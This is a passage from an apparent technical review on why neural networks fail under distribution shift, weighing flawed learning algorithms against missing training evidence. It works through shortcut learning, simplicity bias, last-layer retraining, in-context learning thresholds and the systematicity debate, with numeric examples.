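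Researchers often attribute shortcuts to simplicity bias, a network's tendency to fit the training data with the simplest features available. According to *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), Hermann and colleagues (2024) found that how much a network relies on a feature depends both on how reliably the feature predicts the training labels and on how easily the network can extract it from the input.

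### When the widest margin uses the shortcut

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers use shortcuts even in easy tasks. Earlier theorists had assumed that the reliable feature was noisy or hard to learn. In the tasks Nagarajan and colleagues studied, the reliable feature always gives the right answer and a linear classifier can use it, while the unreliable feature is right only most of the time. They found two ways training can go wrong in these tasks.

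Suppose a linear classifier tells cows from camels using two numbers, r and u. r describes the animal's shape and is positive for cows and negative for camels. u describes the background and is 2 for grass and −2 for sand. The classifier answers "cow" if a weighted sum of r and u is positive. In the training data, most cows stand on grass and most camels stand on sand. These animals form the majority, and the cows on sand and camels on grass form the minority.

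Some cows in the majority have an unusual shape, with r as low as 1, but every cow in the minority has an r of at least 4. The camels mirror these values. Two rules that classify all the training animals correctly are:

| Rule for "cow" | Distance from boundary to nearest majority animal | Distance from boundary to nearest minority animal |
|---|---|---|
| r > 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4r + 3u > 0 | 2 | 2 |

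A classifier's margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. The first rule has a margin of 1. The second rule, which uses the background, has a margin of 2, the widest possible for these data. For a cow with r = 1 on sand, the second rule's sum is 4 − 6 = −2, so it classifies the cow as a camel.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. It requires the majority to lie closer to the boundary than the minority. If some minority cows also had r = 1, the widest-margin rule would ignore the background, however rare those cows were. Real data tend to have the skew, probably because a larger group is more likely to include odd examples. On handwritten digits, Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more examples with a given margin took larger weights, though they only suspect that odd examples are the reason.

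Their theorem makes the relationship precise. Let the unreliable feature be +1 or −1, and scale the weights so that every training example has a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Let κ be the size of the weights needed to separate the minority by the reliable feature alone, divided by the size needed to separate all the data that way. Leaving out some small terms, the weight w on the unreliable feature then satisfies

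1 − 2√κ ≤ w ≤ 1/κ − 1

If κ is close to 1, w must be close to 0. If κ is close to 0, w is at least about 1, so reversing the unreliable feature lowers a score by about 2, enough to change the answer for examples near the boundary.

### When gradient descent is slow to outgrow the shortcut

The second mechanism, statistical skew, works even when the widest-margin rule ignores the shortcut. Let every cow have r = 1 and every camel r = −1, and let u be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. A fraction p of the animals belong to the majority. Both of the classifier's weights start at zero, and training reduces the exponential loss, which is e raised to the power of minus an example's score.

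Let M be the score of a majority animal, which is the sum of the two weights, and m the score of a minority animal, which is their difference. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the scores grow at the rates

dM/dt = 2p·e^(−M) and dm/dt = 2(1 − p)·e^(−m)

where t is the amount of training. The solutions are M = ln(1 + 2pt) and m = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t). The weight on shape is half the sum of these scores, and the weight on background is half their difference. With 90% of the animals in the majority, this gives:

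| Training time t | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Background weight relative to shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 46% |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 8% |

The classifier keeps the shortcut once it has learned it. The weight on the background rises to about 1.10 and stays there, while the weight on shape slowly grows larger. The classifier learns the shortcut early, when all examples have similar losses and the majority examples therefore dominate the gradient. By the time the minority examples could correct this, the losses and gradients are small. With p = 0.5, the weight on the background stays at zero throughout.

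In this example, the classifier always labels a cow on ordinary sand correctly, because the training data includes such cows. Errors appear when the background is more extreme than in training. With u = −3, the classifier mistakes a cow for a camel at t = 10 but not at t = 100.

A shortcut can also be a stronger signal than the reliable feature, like a bright background behind a faint animal. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies this case in a linear model. The model's behaviour changes when the shortcut's strength, multiplied by 2p − 1, exceeds the strength of the reliable feature. The first step of gradient descent also starts to favour the shortcut at this point. With p = 0.9, the shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the reliable feature.

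To see whether statistical skew affects neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with the shortcut agreeing with the label and once with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The geometry stayed the same because copying an image does not move any point. Networks trained on the unbalanced version were nevertheless more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, on handwritten digits and on photographs.

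By the definitions used here, statistical skew is a flaw in the training method. The two datasets contained the same distinct images and differed only in the number of copies. In both, the reliable feature is right for every training image, while the shortcut is wrong for some. This remains true even if one counts the copies as evidence because they make the shortcut look more reliable.

### Coloured digits

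Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, showed experimentally how much the exceptions to a shortcut matter. They coloured handwritten digits so that 80% of the examples of each digit had that digit's own colour. In one version, the remaining 20% had colours that belonged to no digit, and in the other they had the colours of other digits. In the main test, every example had a colour that belonged to a different digit.

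| Colours of the other 20% in training | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy with another digit's colour | Accuracy with entirely new colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours that belong to no digit | 99.6% | 38.7% | 53.3% |
| Colours of other digits | 98.7% | 97.6% | 85.1% |

Both versions broke the link between colour and digit equally often, so the strength of the correlation cannot explain the difference. Ahmed and colleagues say the second version provided "corrective gradients". If red is the colour associated with 5, training on a red 3 penalises a network for treating red as a sign of 5.

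This lends considerable support to the view that evidence is missing. In the first version, every red training digit was a 5, so the rule "answer 5 if the digit is red, and otherwise go by shape" fits the training data perfectly, much as "grue" fits the observed emeralds. The second version excludes this rule by training on examples from the gap, so it hardly tests systematic shift any more.

The data in the first version did, however, give some reason to prefer shape over colour. Shape predicted the answer for every digit, whatever its colour, and one rule based on shape is simpler than a rule with a special case for each colour. Ahmed and colleagues make the same point about chairs. If most chairs are red but all of them have backs and legs, the few that are not red suggest that redness matters less.

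The network could evidently recognise digits by shape. Even if all its in-distribution errors fell on the 20% of digits with unusual colours, it classified about 98% of those digits correctly, and their colours presumably did not identify the digit. But its use of shape depended on colour, since its accuracy fell to 53% on entirely new colours, to which no shortcut in the training data applied.

### Features that are present but wrongly weighted

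The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers extract, so a network might extract the right feature but give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) by keeping the earlier layers fixed and training a new last layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut did not predict the answer.

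In one task, Waterbirds, a network must tell water birds from land birds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land or a land bird on water. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 74.9%, and training a new last layer raised it to 92.9%. In a hair-colour task, where few of the blond people in the data were men, the same method raised accuracy on the worst group from 46.9% to 88.3%.

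In a variant of Waterbirds where the background always matched the type of bird in training, the worst group's accuracy was 38.4%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%. Its weights had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs, which may have supplied the bird features, so they also trained networks from scratch. Each image had an easy digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks scored 0% on images where they disagreed. For two of the three kinds of harder picture, a simple classifier could still predict the right answer from the network's features. The exception was telling cars from trucks, the hardest of the three tasks. When the halves disagreed in as few as 1% of training images, this method recovered the harder feature for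 all three.

These results show that the failure lies in the last layer's weights, but not that the original data contained enough evidence to set those weights correctly. The new layer learned from balanced data, which supplied the same kind of correction as the red 3s.

Earlier work had reported gains even from retraining the last layer on unbalanced data. To investigate, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of the original training data and the retraining data while holding the amount of data constant. Retraining produced significant gains only when the new data were better balanced than the original data, so balance seems to matter much more than retraining itself. They had expected the way features cluster during training to explain the gains, but their measurements did not support this.

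Retraining the last layer also has limits. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues tested it on a network that relied more on texture than on shape. When the two conflicted, the network classified images by shape 21% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with misleading textures raised this only to 34%. Since training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%, much of the problem with shape lay in the features.

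### Feature contamination

Removing shortcuts from the training data does not always remove the failure. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva built a dataset without any correlation they could think of between its interpretable factors. Classifiers still did worse out of distribution than in distribution.

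In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose a cause that involves no shortcut. They began with CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of images and captions and performs well under many distribution shifts. They trained randomly initialised networks of the same design to reproduce CLIP's internal representation of each training image. They then fitted the same kind of simple classifier to the original representations and to the copies.

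The copies did about as well as the originals in distribution but much worse out of distribution. On variants of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, copying closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary and pretrained networks, and it did less well on two other datasets. Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts cannot explain this, because a shortcut in CLIP's representations should have hurt both the originals and the copies.

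Their explanation starts with how a single unit learns. Suppose a unit helps signal "cow". Gradient descent adds some of the image to the unit's weights for each cow and subtracts some for each camel. If the background has an average strength of 0.5 in both classes, its effects on the weights should cancel, and they do in a linear network, where every image affects every unit.

Most networks use units that output zero when their total input is negative, and an image that leaves a unit at zero does not change its weights. As a unit specialises in cows, it might respond to 90% of cows and only 10% of camels. The cows add 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to its background weight, and the camels subtract only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. This simple sum ignores the background's own effect on whether the unit responds. The unit becomes sensitive to the background even though the background does not help predict the answer.

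A unit that responds to both a cow's shape and the background does no harm while backgrounds stay as they were in training. But suppose the shape contributes 0.6 to the unit's input and the background 0.5. If a new kind of background contributes −0.7 instead, the total falls to −0.1 and the unit outputs zero, so it no longer carries information about the cow's shape. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a two-layer network under conditions like these, the training loss approaches zero while the loss on shifted backgrounds stays large. A linear network does not pick up the background in this way.

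The proof is good evidence that a learning algorithm can cause this failure. Negative backgrounds never occur in training, so the data don't strictly determine the correct answers for them. But the reliable features predict every training label, the background predicts none, and a linear network trained on the same data learns to ignore the background.

The copying experiment is less decisive because the new networks had to match CLIP only on the training images, so the data did not determine their output on other kinds of image. Evidence that contamination causes failures in large networks is also indirect. When Zhang and colleagues added red borders to photographs, unrelated to their labels, the features the network learned showed clear colour differences. They conjecture that pretraining on diverse data reduces the problem by making the network represent such features more linearly.

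### How far simplicity bias explains the failures

Recent work suggests that a preference for simple features can protect a network as well as mislead it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. With N training examples, the cost of using a rule is

cost of describing the rule + N × extra cost per example

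The extra bits per example measure how much worse a rule predicts the labels than the best possible rule. Suppose a colour shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 extra bits per example, while a rule based on digit shape takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.1 extra bits per example. The shortcut has the shorter total length until 2,250 examples, after which the shape rule does. A third rule might use both shape and a complicated set of watermarks, taking 5,000 bits to describe and 0.02 extra bits per example. It has the shortest total length after 50,000 examples, but it fails if the watermarks change.

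Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on coloured digits, some with watermarks. As the amount of data grew, networks switched from using colour to using shape in one setting, and from shape to watermarks in another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. More data from the same source can therefore make a network less robust by leading it to learn complicated but unreliable features.

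The agreement is impressive, but it depends on an unusual measure of simplicity. Marty and colleagues estimated a rule's description length from how quickly a network learned the rule's feature when no other feature was useful. So the theory predicts which feature a network will use from how easily networks learn each one, but doesn't explain why some are easier to learn. It also implies that more of the same data will not stop a network from using a simple shortcut that is right for every training example, since such a shortcut adds no extra description length per example.

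*When Data Imbalance Helps* offers another reason why a network might abandon a shortcut. Once the shortcut handles the majority well, those examples produce little gradient, so the exceptions have relatively more influence. In the cow and camel example, the majority's pull on the weights is nine times as strong as the minority's at first, but only about 4% stronger by t = 100. The two pulls only even out in that linear example, but the paper proposes that in capable networks the exceptions can overcome the bias.

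Whether simplicity bias helps also depends on the task. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied the strength of the bias and found that the best level differed between kinds of test.

The bias towards shortcuts seems to have reduced accuracy in a study of prostate cancer. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compares images of the same tissue made with a standard stain and with infrared light, which carries more chemical information. Networks trained to find tumours scored 83.9% on stained images of new patients but only 76.4% on infrared ones. Accuracy rose to 83.2% when another network first converted the infrared images into imitation stained ones, so the infrared images contained the information needed to do better.

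The infrared networks learned to rely on the average chemical signal. Removing all spatial detail and retraining changed their accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but lowered the accuracy of the networks for stained images by more than 20 points. Oh and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between simplicity bias and infrared data. However, the conversion network had learned from paired infrared and stained images, so it added information about tissue structure that the tumour labels alone did not provide.

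## Flawed algorithm or too little evidence: how experiments tell them apart

The infrared study left open whether its networks had a flawed algorithm or too little evidence. Better training examples should fix a lack of evidence without any change to the network, but fixing a flawed algorithm requires changing the architecture or the training method, and more examples of the same kind will not help much.

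The amount of evidence a learner needs depends on its inductive bias, so no experiment can show that the 90 sums left in the addition table after removing a row are enough for every learner. An experiment can show that they are enough for a learner with a plausible bias, or that a particular change makes a failing network succeed.

If researchers add examples from the gap to the training data, the network no longer faces a systematic shift. They can instead vary the rest of the training data, retrain the network from different random initialisations, analyse its errors, or train it to generalise.

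### Adding variety outside the gap

If a network fails because several rules fit its training data, more varied examples may eliminate some of those rules, even if none of the examples comes from the gap in the data. If its algorithm is flawed, the network should keep failing despite the added variety. One such experiment added phrases with "beside" to COGS. Other studies increase the variety step by step to find how much a network needs.

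In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on rules of the form z = ax + by (mod 29). Each of the 841 choices of a and b is a separate task. The network receives up to 32 examples of x, y and z from one task and has to predict z for new values of x and y, without receiving a or b. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the network picks up the task from its input while its weights stay fixed.

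A six-layer transformer trained on few tasks could answer new questions only about those tasks, but with 256 or more training tasks it could also solve tasks absent from training. Its accuracy on the training tasks fell at the same time, which He and colleagues interpret as a change of algorithm, from recognising which stored task the examples came from to working out the answer from the examples themselves.

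Suppose the examples show that (2, 3) gives 7 and (1, 5) gives 4. Doubling the first example shows that (4, 6) gives 14, and adding the two shows that (3, 8) gives 11, whatever a and b are. Two-layer networks mostly rescaled single examples. Four-layer networks could also combine examples, and they solved unseen tasks almost perfectly when given about ten examples.

The threshold suggests that the networks had lacked evidence. But greater variety in the training tasks makes memorising harder as well as ruling out wrong rules, and He and colleagues think the network changed its method because it could no longer store every task. A lack of evidence also does not explain why, with 256 training tasks, the six-layer network learned to solve unseen tasks and then lost the ability as training continued on the same tasks. The study sampled its training tasks from across the whole set, so the unseen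 tasks did not form a separate region.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of tasks out of training. In their main experiment, each task was a direction w in ten-dimensional space, and the answer for an input x was the inner product of w and x. All the training directions lay within a chosen angle of one fixed direction. When that angle was below about 120°, the transformers did well only on directions inside the training region. Above about 120°, they did about equally well on all directions, including those almost opposite the fixed one. Random noise in the answers raised the threshold to about 135°, but the number of layers (two, three or ten) made no difference.

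In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a given direction, compared with 75% in three dimensions. The threshold was close to 120° in both cases, so the angle between training and test tasks seems to matter more than the proportion of tasks missing from training.

Goddard and colleagues also consider an ideal learner that is given the exact set of training directions. It makes the best possible predictions in distribution but always fails in the gap, because it excludes every direction outside the training region. The transformers that succeeded in the gap did so because they had not become this specialised. Transformers trained on a narrow region did, however, benefit from specialising, as they needed fewer examples there than ordinary least squares, the standard general method for fitting a linear rule.

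This makes the failures below 120° hard to classify. Each test input contained 50 examples, and ten are normally enough to determine the direction when there is no noise. A learner that gave even a tiny probability to directions outside the training region would have found the right one. The examples therefore fully determined the task, but nothing in training had shown that such tasks could occur.

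Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, measured variety in bits. They used a version of SCAN with eight verbs, in which every command has two parts, as in "squat twice and crawl left". In training, one verb, such as "jump", appeared on only one side of "and". In the test, it always appeared on the other side. (With "after", the sides were reversed.) The variety of verbs on the side where "jump" appeared in training is the entropy

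H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the proportion of commands with a given verb there. H is 0 bits if the verb is always "jump" and 3 bits if all eight verbs are equally common.

Transformers, recurrent networks and convolutional networks all did badly at low entropy and well at high entropy. At 2 bits of entropy, the transformer's accuracy was close to 100% when all eight verbs occurred on that side, even though "jump" made up about 63% of the occurrences. When only four verbs occurred there, equally often, its accuracy was about 80%. At a given entropy, increasing the number of different training commands from 3,000 to 6,000 made little difference, and larger networks did no better.

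Wold and colleagues also tested a network with a built-in symmetry that treats all verbs as interchangeable. It solved the task at every level, including 0 bits, so the same data were enough for this network but not for the others. Whether the ordinary networks were flawed depends on whether it is reasonable to expect a learner to assume that verbs are interchangeable. At 0 bits, the data gave the ordinary networks little reason to do so, because they could always write "jump" for that part of the command without reading the verb.

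The test commands used all eight verbs on that side, so raising the entropy also gave the networks practice with verbs from the test. Some of the improvement may have come from this smaller shift between training and test, much as denser rotation angles helped with the missing digits. Variety does not help with every shift. Goddard and colleagues cite work in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all their training tasks, and other work in which transformers largely failed when the relation between inputs and answers changed, even after varied training.

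### Retraining from different random starts

A network's starting weights and the order of its training examples are usually random. If several rules fit the training data and nothing else favours one of them, different runs should sometimes learn different rules while scoring equally well in distribution. If every run fails in the same way, the cause is more likely to be a bias in the architecture or the training method.

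Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept properly nested strings of brackets, such as "()(())", and to reject strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could get every training string right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two numbers. These methods give different answers on strings like "())(", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested, and the training data contained no such strings. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same two kinds they were trained on.

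In the gap, the networks fell into distinct groups. One of the two main groups followed the counting rule and the other followed the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending partly on chance, so the data clearly did not determine which one they learned. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made two-layer networks more likely to learn the nesting rule but three-layer networks more likely to learn the counting rule. A general preference for simple rules cannot explain this unless what counts as simple depends on the architecture.

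The one-layer networks' consistent bias does not make their algorithm flawed. Counting fits every training string, so there was as little evidence for their solution as for the others. Calling it flawed would require some reason to think that the data supported nesting over counting.

A third group, some one-layer networks trained without weight decay, looks more like a flawed algorithm. These networks accepted a string in the gap whenever it began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this rule alone in training, because it wrongly accepts half of the strings that a network should reject. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar kinds of string. But the training data did not exclude even this behaviour, because the rule "accept strings that have equal numbers and begin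 with an opening bracket" fits all of it.

The same reasoning applies to earlier results. In the original SCAN experiment, every network design failed on almost all combinations with "jump", which suggests that they shared a bias. In COGS, transformers always scored close to zero on phrases inside subjects until Moisio and colleagues added indirect evidence. The transformers' scores then varied widely between runs, as one would expect if the data had begun to support the right rule but did not yet rule out others.

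Li and colleagues could also partly predict which rule a network would follow in the gap without testing it there. Some networks had attention heads that tracked how deeply each bracket was nested in strings of the training kind, and these networks usually followed the nesting rule in the gap. But when the researchers disabled such heads, they found that some had been making the network less likely to follow that rule. A structure inside a network can therefore help predict the network's algorithm even if it doesn't carry out that algorithm.

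### Taking an addition failure apart

Researchers can also try to find and repair the cause of a failure. If accuracy recovers after a repair that adds no information about the gap, the network had enough evidence but used it badly. The clearest example is the looped transformer that could combine facts once its intermediate result had the right form.

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, tried to separate the problems behind a failure in addition. Shintani trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. These sums cover all 200 rules for adding a single column, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. A person who knew those rules could add numbers of any length, but the networks failed on almost every three-digit sum. Shintani identified four problems, each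 visible only after extra training data had reduced the one before it.

| Problem | Extra training data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small sums failed in a three-digit layout, as in 049+007=0056 | The same small sums in that layout | Accuracy on them rose from 0.1% to 44.3% |
| The hundreds digit only recorded whether there was a carry | Examples aimed at that digit | The first two digits were right in 69% of sums without a carry into the hundreds, up from almost none |
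| The first two digits were right but the last two were wrong | Examples that paired the last digits with the correct first ones | Accuracy on whole answers rose from 31–42% to 54–70% |
| The tens digit was too low without a carry into the hundreds and too high with one | Examples aimed at these errors | Accuracy on the hardest sums rose from 66.4% to 82.2% |

The content of the extra data mattered, not only the amount. For the last three problems, Shintani compared each repair with a control group that received the same number of extra examples without the targeted content. For the hundreds digit, the control group hardly improved.

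Missing evidence explains the error in the hundreds digit well. The largest sum of two numbers below 100 is 198, so the hundreds digit in training was always 0 or 1 and equal to the carry from the tens. A network that simply outputs this carry as the hundreds digit gets that digit right in every training sum. A learner that applied the same column rule everywhere would avoid the mistake, but a network that learns each position separately has no evidence that the hundreds digit can be anything other than the carry.

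The later repairs are weaker evidence about what the network could have learned from the original data. The control group for the hundreds digit received repeated examples from within the training range, so the targeted examples apparently came from outside it. If so, the network was trained on part of what the original data left out. The experiment still locates the errors, but it cannot establish that the two-digit sums alone provided enough evidence. The networks were also tiny, and the layout repair lowered accuracy on ordinary two-digit sums from 92.0% to 58.9%.

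Shintani also calculated how well a simple program would do if it looked up column rules in the training sums. If a random fifth of the two-digit sums is left out of training, the rest still contain every rule, so the program gets all the missing sums right. If all sums with certain pairs of units digits are left out, it gets none of them right, or 85% if it can also swap the order of the two numbers. Baselines like these show how much a learner with a known bias can infer from the data, and a network that does worse is easier to call flawed.

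### Training a network to generalise

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks cannot explain why anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In their view, nothing about a neural network guarantees that the two abilities go together.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer with meta-learning. Each training problem used a new invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. The network received a few example phrases with their translations and then had to translate a new phrase.

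In the main comparison, 25 people and the network each saw 14 examples and translated ten new phrases. People got 80.7% right, and the network got 82.4% right when it sampled answers according to the probabilities it gave them. When the network always gave its most probable answer, the best training run got everything right. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, though this is less surprising because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training. Meta-learning brought error rates below 1% on SCAN and on the parts of COGS that test new words. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* also reports that a network trained by meta-learning could combine colours and animals in ways its examples had not shown.

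These results show that a standard transformer can do what the "jump" test requires, so the earlier failures were not due to a fixed limit of neural networks. But they do not show that the original SCAN data were enough. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words between training problems, which taught the network that it could treat one verb like another. Meta-learning thus gave the network a useful bias by adding evidence. Wold and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it creates training examples with meanings that the original language does not have. The benchmark tests also focused on new words and combinations of words rather than new sentence structures, such as phrases inside subjects.

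### Failures after meta-learning

Two groups of critics re-examined the networks that Lake and Baroni had released. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that, ignoring the names of words and colours, 179 of the 200 validation languages had the same combination of operations as at least one of the 100,000 training languages. The network might therefore have remembered combinations of operations and only filled in the names. On the three hardest validation languages, it got 41%, 52% and 54% of answers right, and in one of them it confused "twice" with "thrice". However, this was apparently the version trained partly on human-like mistakes, so some errors were to be expected.

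In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested a version of the network trained only on correct answers. They kept the study examples from the original experiment, generated 100 new phrases to translate, and tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network translated 51 phrases correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

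They closely examined one phrase, which in English words might read "blue surround pink after pink thrice". The examples showed "pink" only on its own. The right answer is three pink circles followed by blue, pink, blue. The network got this right for only 46% of the assignments, although it could handle the very similar "pink surround pink after pink thrice". Its accuracy also depended on which colour appeared only on its own, with 62% for green but 16% for yellow. Lake privately suggested shuffling the order of the examples, which raised accuracy to 64% overall but only to 41% for yellow.

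The network was trained only on operations that produced two to eight circles, and it also had trouble with operations outside that range. It could not learn to write a circle nine times, or even once. It could not reliably copy the translation of such an operation even when the translation was given in its own examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network on operations both shorter and longer than four circles, but none of length four. This network could not reliably repeat a circle four times.

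These failures have more than one explanation. The failures with nine circles are partly due to missing evidence, since nothing in training showed that operations could be that long. Meta-learning had closed the gap between old and new words, but not the gap between old and new operations. The differences between colours are harder to explain this way. Colours play no part in the rules, and the training languages assigned them to words arbitrarily, so the data supported treating all colours alike. By the definitions used here, the differences are good evidence of a flawed algorithm.

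Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases, so their results do not show how far the network falls short of human performance. They strongly suspect that people would do better, and it would be surprising if people found yellow much harder than green. Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply.

### Behaviour and representation

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that perfect scores would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. They imagine a language with only four sentences, made from two names and one relation. A mind could store the four sentences as a list and use each one correctly, but the list would not explain why every mind that has three of the sentences also has the fourth. Representing the names and the relation separately would explain it, because the same parts make up all four sentences.

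In the addition table example, a lookup table with all 100 sums and a learner with one value per digit both score 100%. Their scores differ only if someone removes a row before training.

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, warn that researchers often draw conclusions about representations from behavioural tests. A high score is weak evidence of systematic representations if the network could have reached it without them. To judge this, they recommend asking what the training data contained, using a scale Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A network has weak systematicity if it handles new combinations in which each word is in a position where it appeared during training. It has strong systematicity if it can also handle words in new positions, as the "jump" test and the missing row require.

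A low score is also ambiguous, even on a well-designed test. Vegner and colleagues point out that a network may have systematic representations that a later part of the network cannot use. This happened in the two-step questions, and only looking inside the network could distinguish this problem from a failure to find the right person.

### Exact and approximate computation

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard, arguing that a model generalises out of distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A close approximation is not enough, because its accuracy depends on the region of data it was fitted to.

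Their simplest example is a network that learns the curve x². Units that output zero for negative inputs usually rise in a straight line for positive ones, so a network made of them can only join straight pieces together. If a piece of width h meets the curve at both ends, it is wrong in between by up to

h² · max|f″| / 8

where f″ measures how sharply the curve bends. For x², f″ is 2, so a piece of width 1 is off by up to 0.25. More data help the network to put the joints in better places. In one experiment with 12 units, going from 5 to 150 training points reduced the largest error from 0.399 to 0.052.

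More data from the training range cannot make the network's last linear piece bend outside that range. Suppose the target is x², training ends at x = 4, and the network has learned the right value and slope there. At x = 10 its straight line gives 64, while the correct answer is 100. Beyond x = 4, the error is (x − 4)².

Rocha and colleagues count a calculation as exact even if it isn't symbolic or all-or-nothing. For example, calculating an exact probability qualifies, although the result can be any number from 0 to 1. A fitted network does not qualify, even if it rounds its output to yes or no. A system with a logical component can also fail the criterion if its answer depends on a fitted estimate at any step. On this view, the usual remedies, such as built-in symmetries, work because a person has already supplied the right structure.

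The argument is convincing for curves that continue without limit and for long calculations in which small errors accumulate, but it seems too strong as a general claim about gaps. Above the 120° threshold, Goddard and colleagues' transformers had small errors that never reached zero, yet they did well on tasks almost opposite to the centre of their training region. In the missing row of the addition table, a network only has to give the right answer the highest score, so an approximation that is off by less than half a unit would be enough.

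The criterion also suggests a way to find out which answers the training data determine. Rocha and colleagues tested points far from the training data in a wave pattern. Using a model that had recovered the exact type of rule, they could establish that the data determined the answer for 56.3% of these points. For the rest, even a learner with the right bias had too little evidence. Groups of ordinary neural networks were confidently wrong about points whose answers the data did determine. Networks with the same bias can agree on a wrong answer, even though researchers often take agreement within such a group as a sign of reliability.

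## What each view predicts when a model is first trained on the full data

When a network has trained only on restricted data, its failure on the excluded cases can come from a flawed algorithm or from missing evidence. In full-data pretraining, the network instead learns the whole task first, and researchers then test what kind of solution it has found.

Suppose a network trains on all 100 sums in the addition table until it gets every one right. Four questions follow:

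- A: Does it answer the formerly missing sums, from 7+0 to 7+9?
- B: Does it still answer them after further training on the other 90 sums alone?
- C: If researchers teach it a new symbol in second place only, can it use that symbol in first place?
- D: If further training raises the other 90 answers by one, do the ten untouched answers rise too?

### Why success on the full table decides nothing

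All four views predict success on A. On the evidence view, the ten extra sums supply the missing evidence. On the symmetry view, the network no longer has to infer 7+3 from 3+7, because it has trained on both. On the pattern-matching view, the coverage includes every training input by definition. On the shortcut view, a feature that fails in the row now causes training errors, which the network has to correct, even if it does so only by memorizing the exceptions.

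A network that cannot generalize to cases missing from its training data still succeeds on A, because the full data includes those cases. Even a lookup table would pass. Success on A therefore doesn't show that the network was sound and merely lacked data.

Perin and Deny accept that very large datasets may be enough in some cases, which is compatible with their claim that ordinary networks do not learn symmetries. An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* shows that a model can recall facts from its training text and still fail to answer questions about them. A model trained on invented biographies predicted the first word fragment of each fact with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it could answer almost no questions about the other half.

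Failure on A would be more informative, because it would suggest that the network was too small or had trained too briefly to learn the answers. None of the four views would then be needed to explain its original failure.

### Further training on the other 90 sums

The 90 sums in question B fit the rule the network has already learned. They also fit many other rules, but if further training keeps the network close to the one it has, it should still answer the sums in the missing row correctly.

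Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a result of this kind for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They assume that the fine-tuning inputs do not vary in every possible direction and that the loss has a minimum. Gradient descent then ends at

final weights = part set by the fine-tuning data + part of the starting weights that those data cannot change

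The learner that gives each digit a separate value for each place behaves the same way. Training on the 90 sums never changes the value it assigns to a first-place 7, so that value stays arbitrary if the learner started from random values and correct if it was pretrained on the full data. The fine-tuning data and learning rule are the same in both cases.

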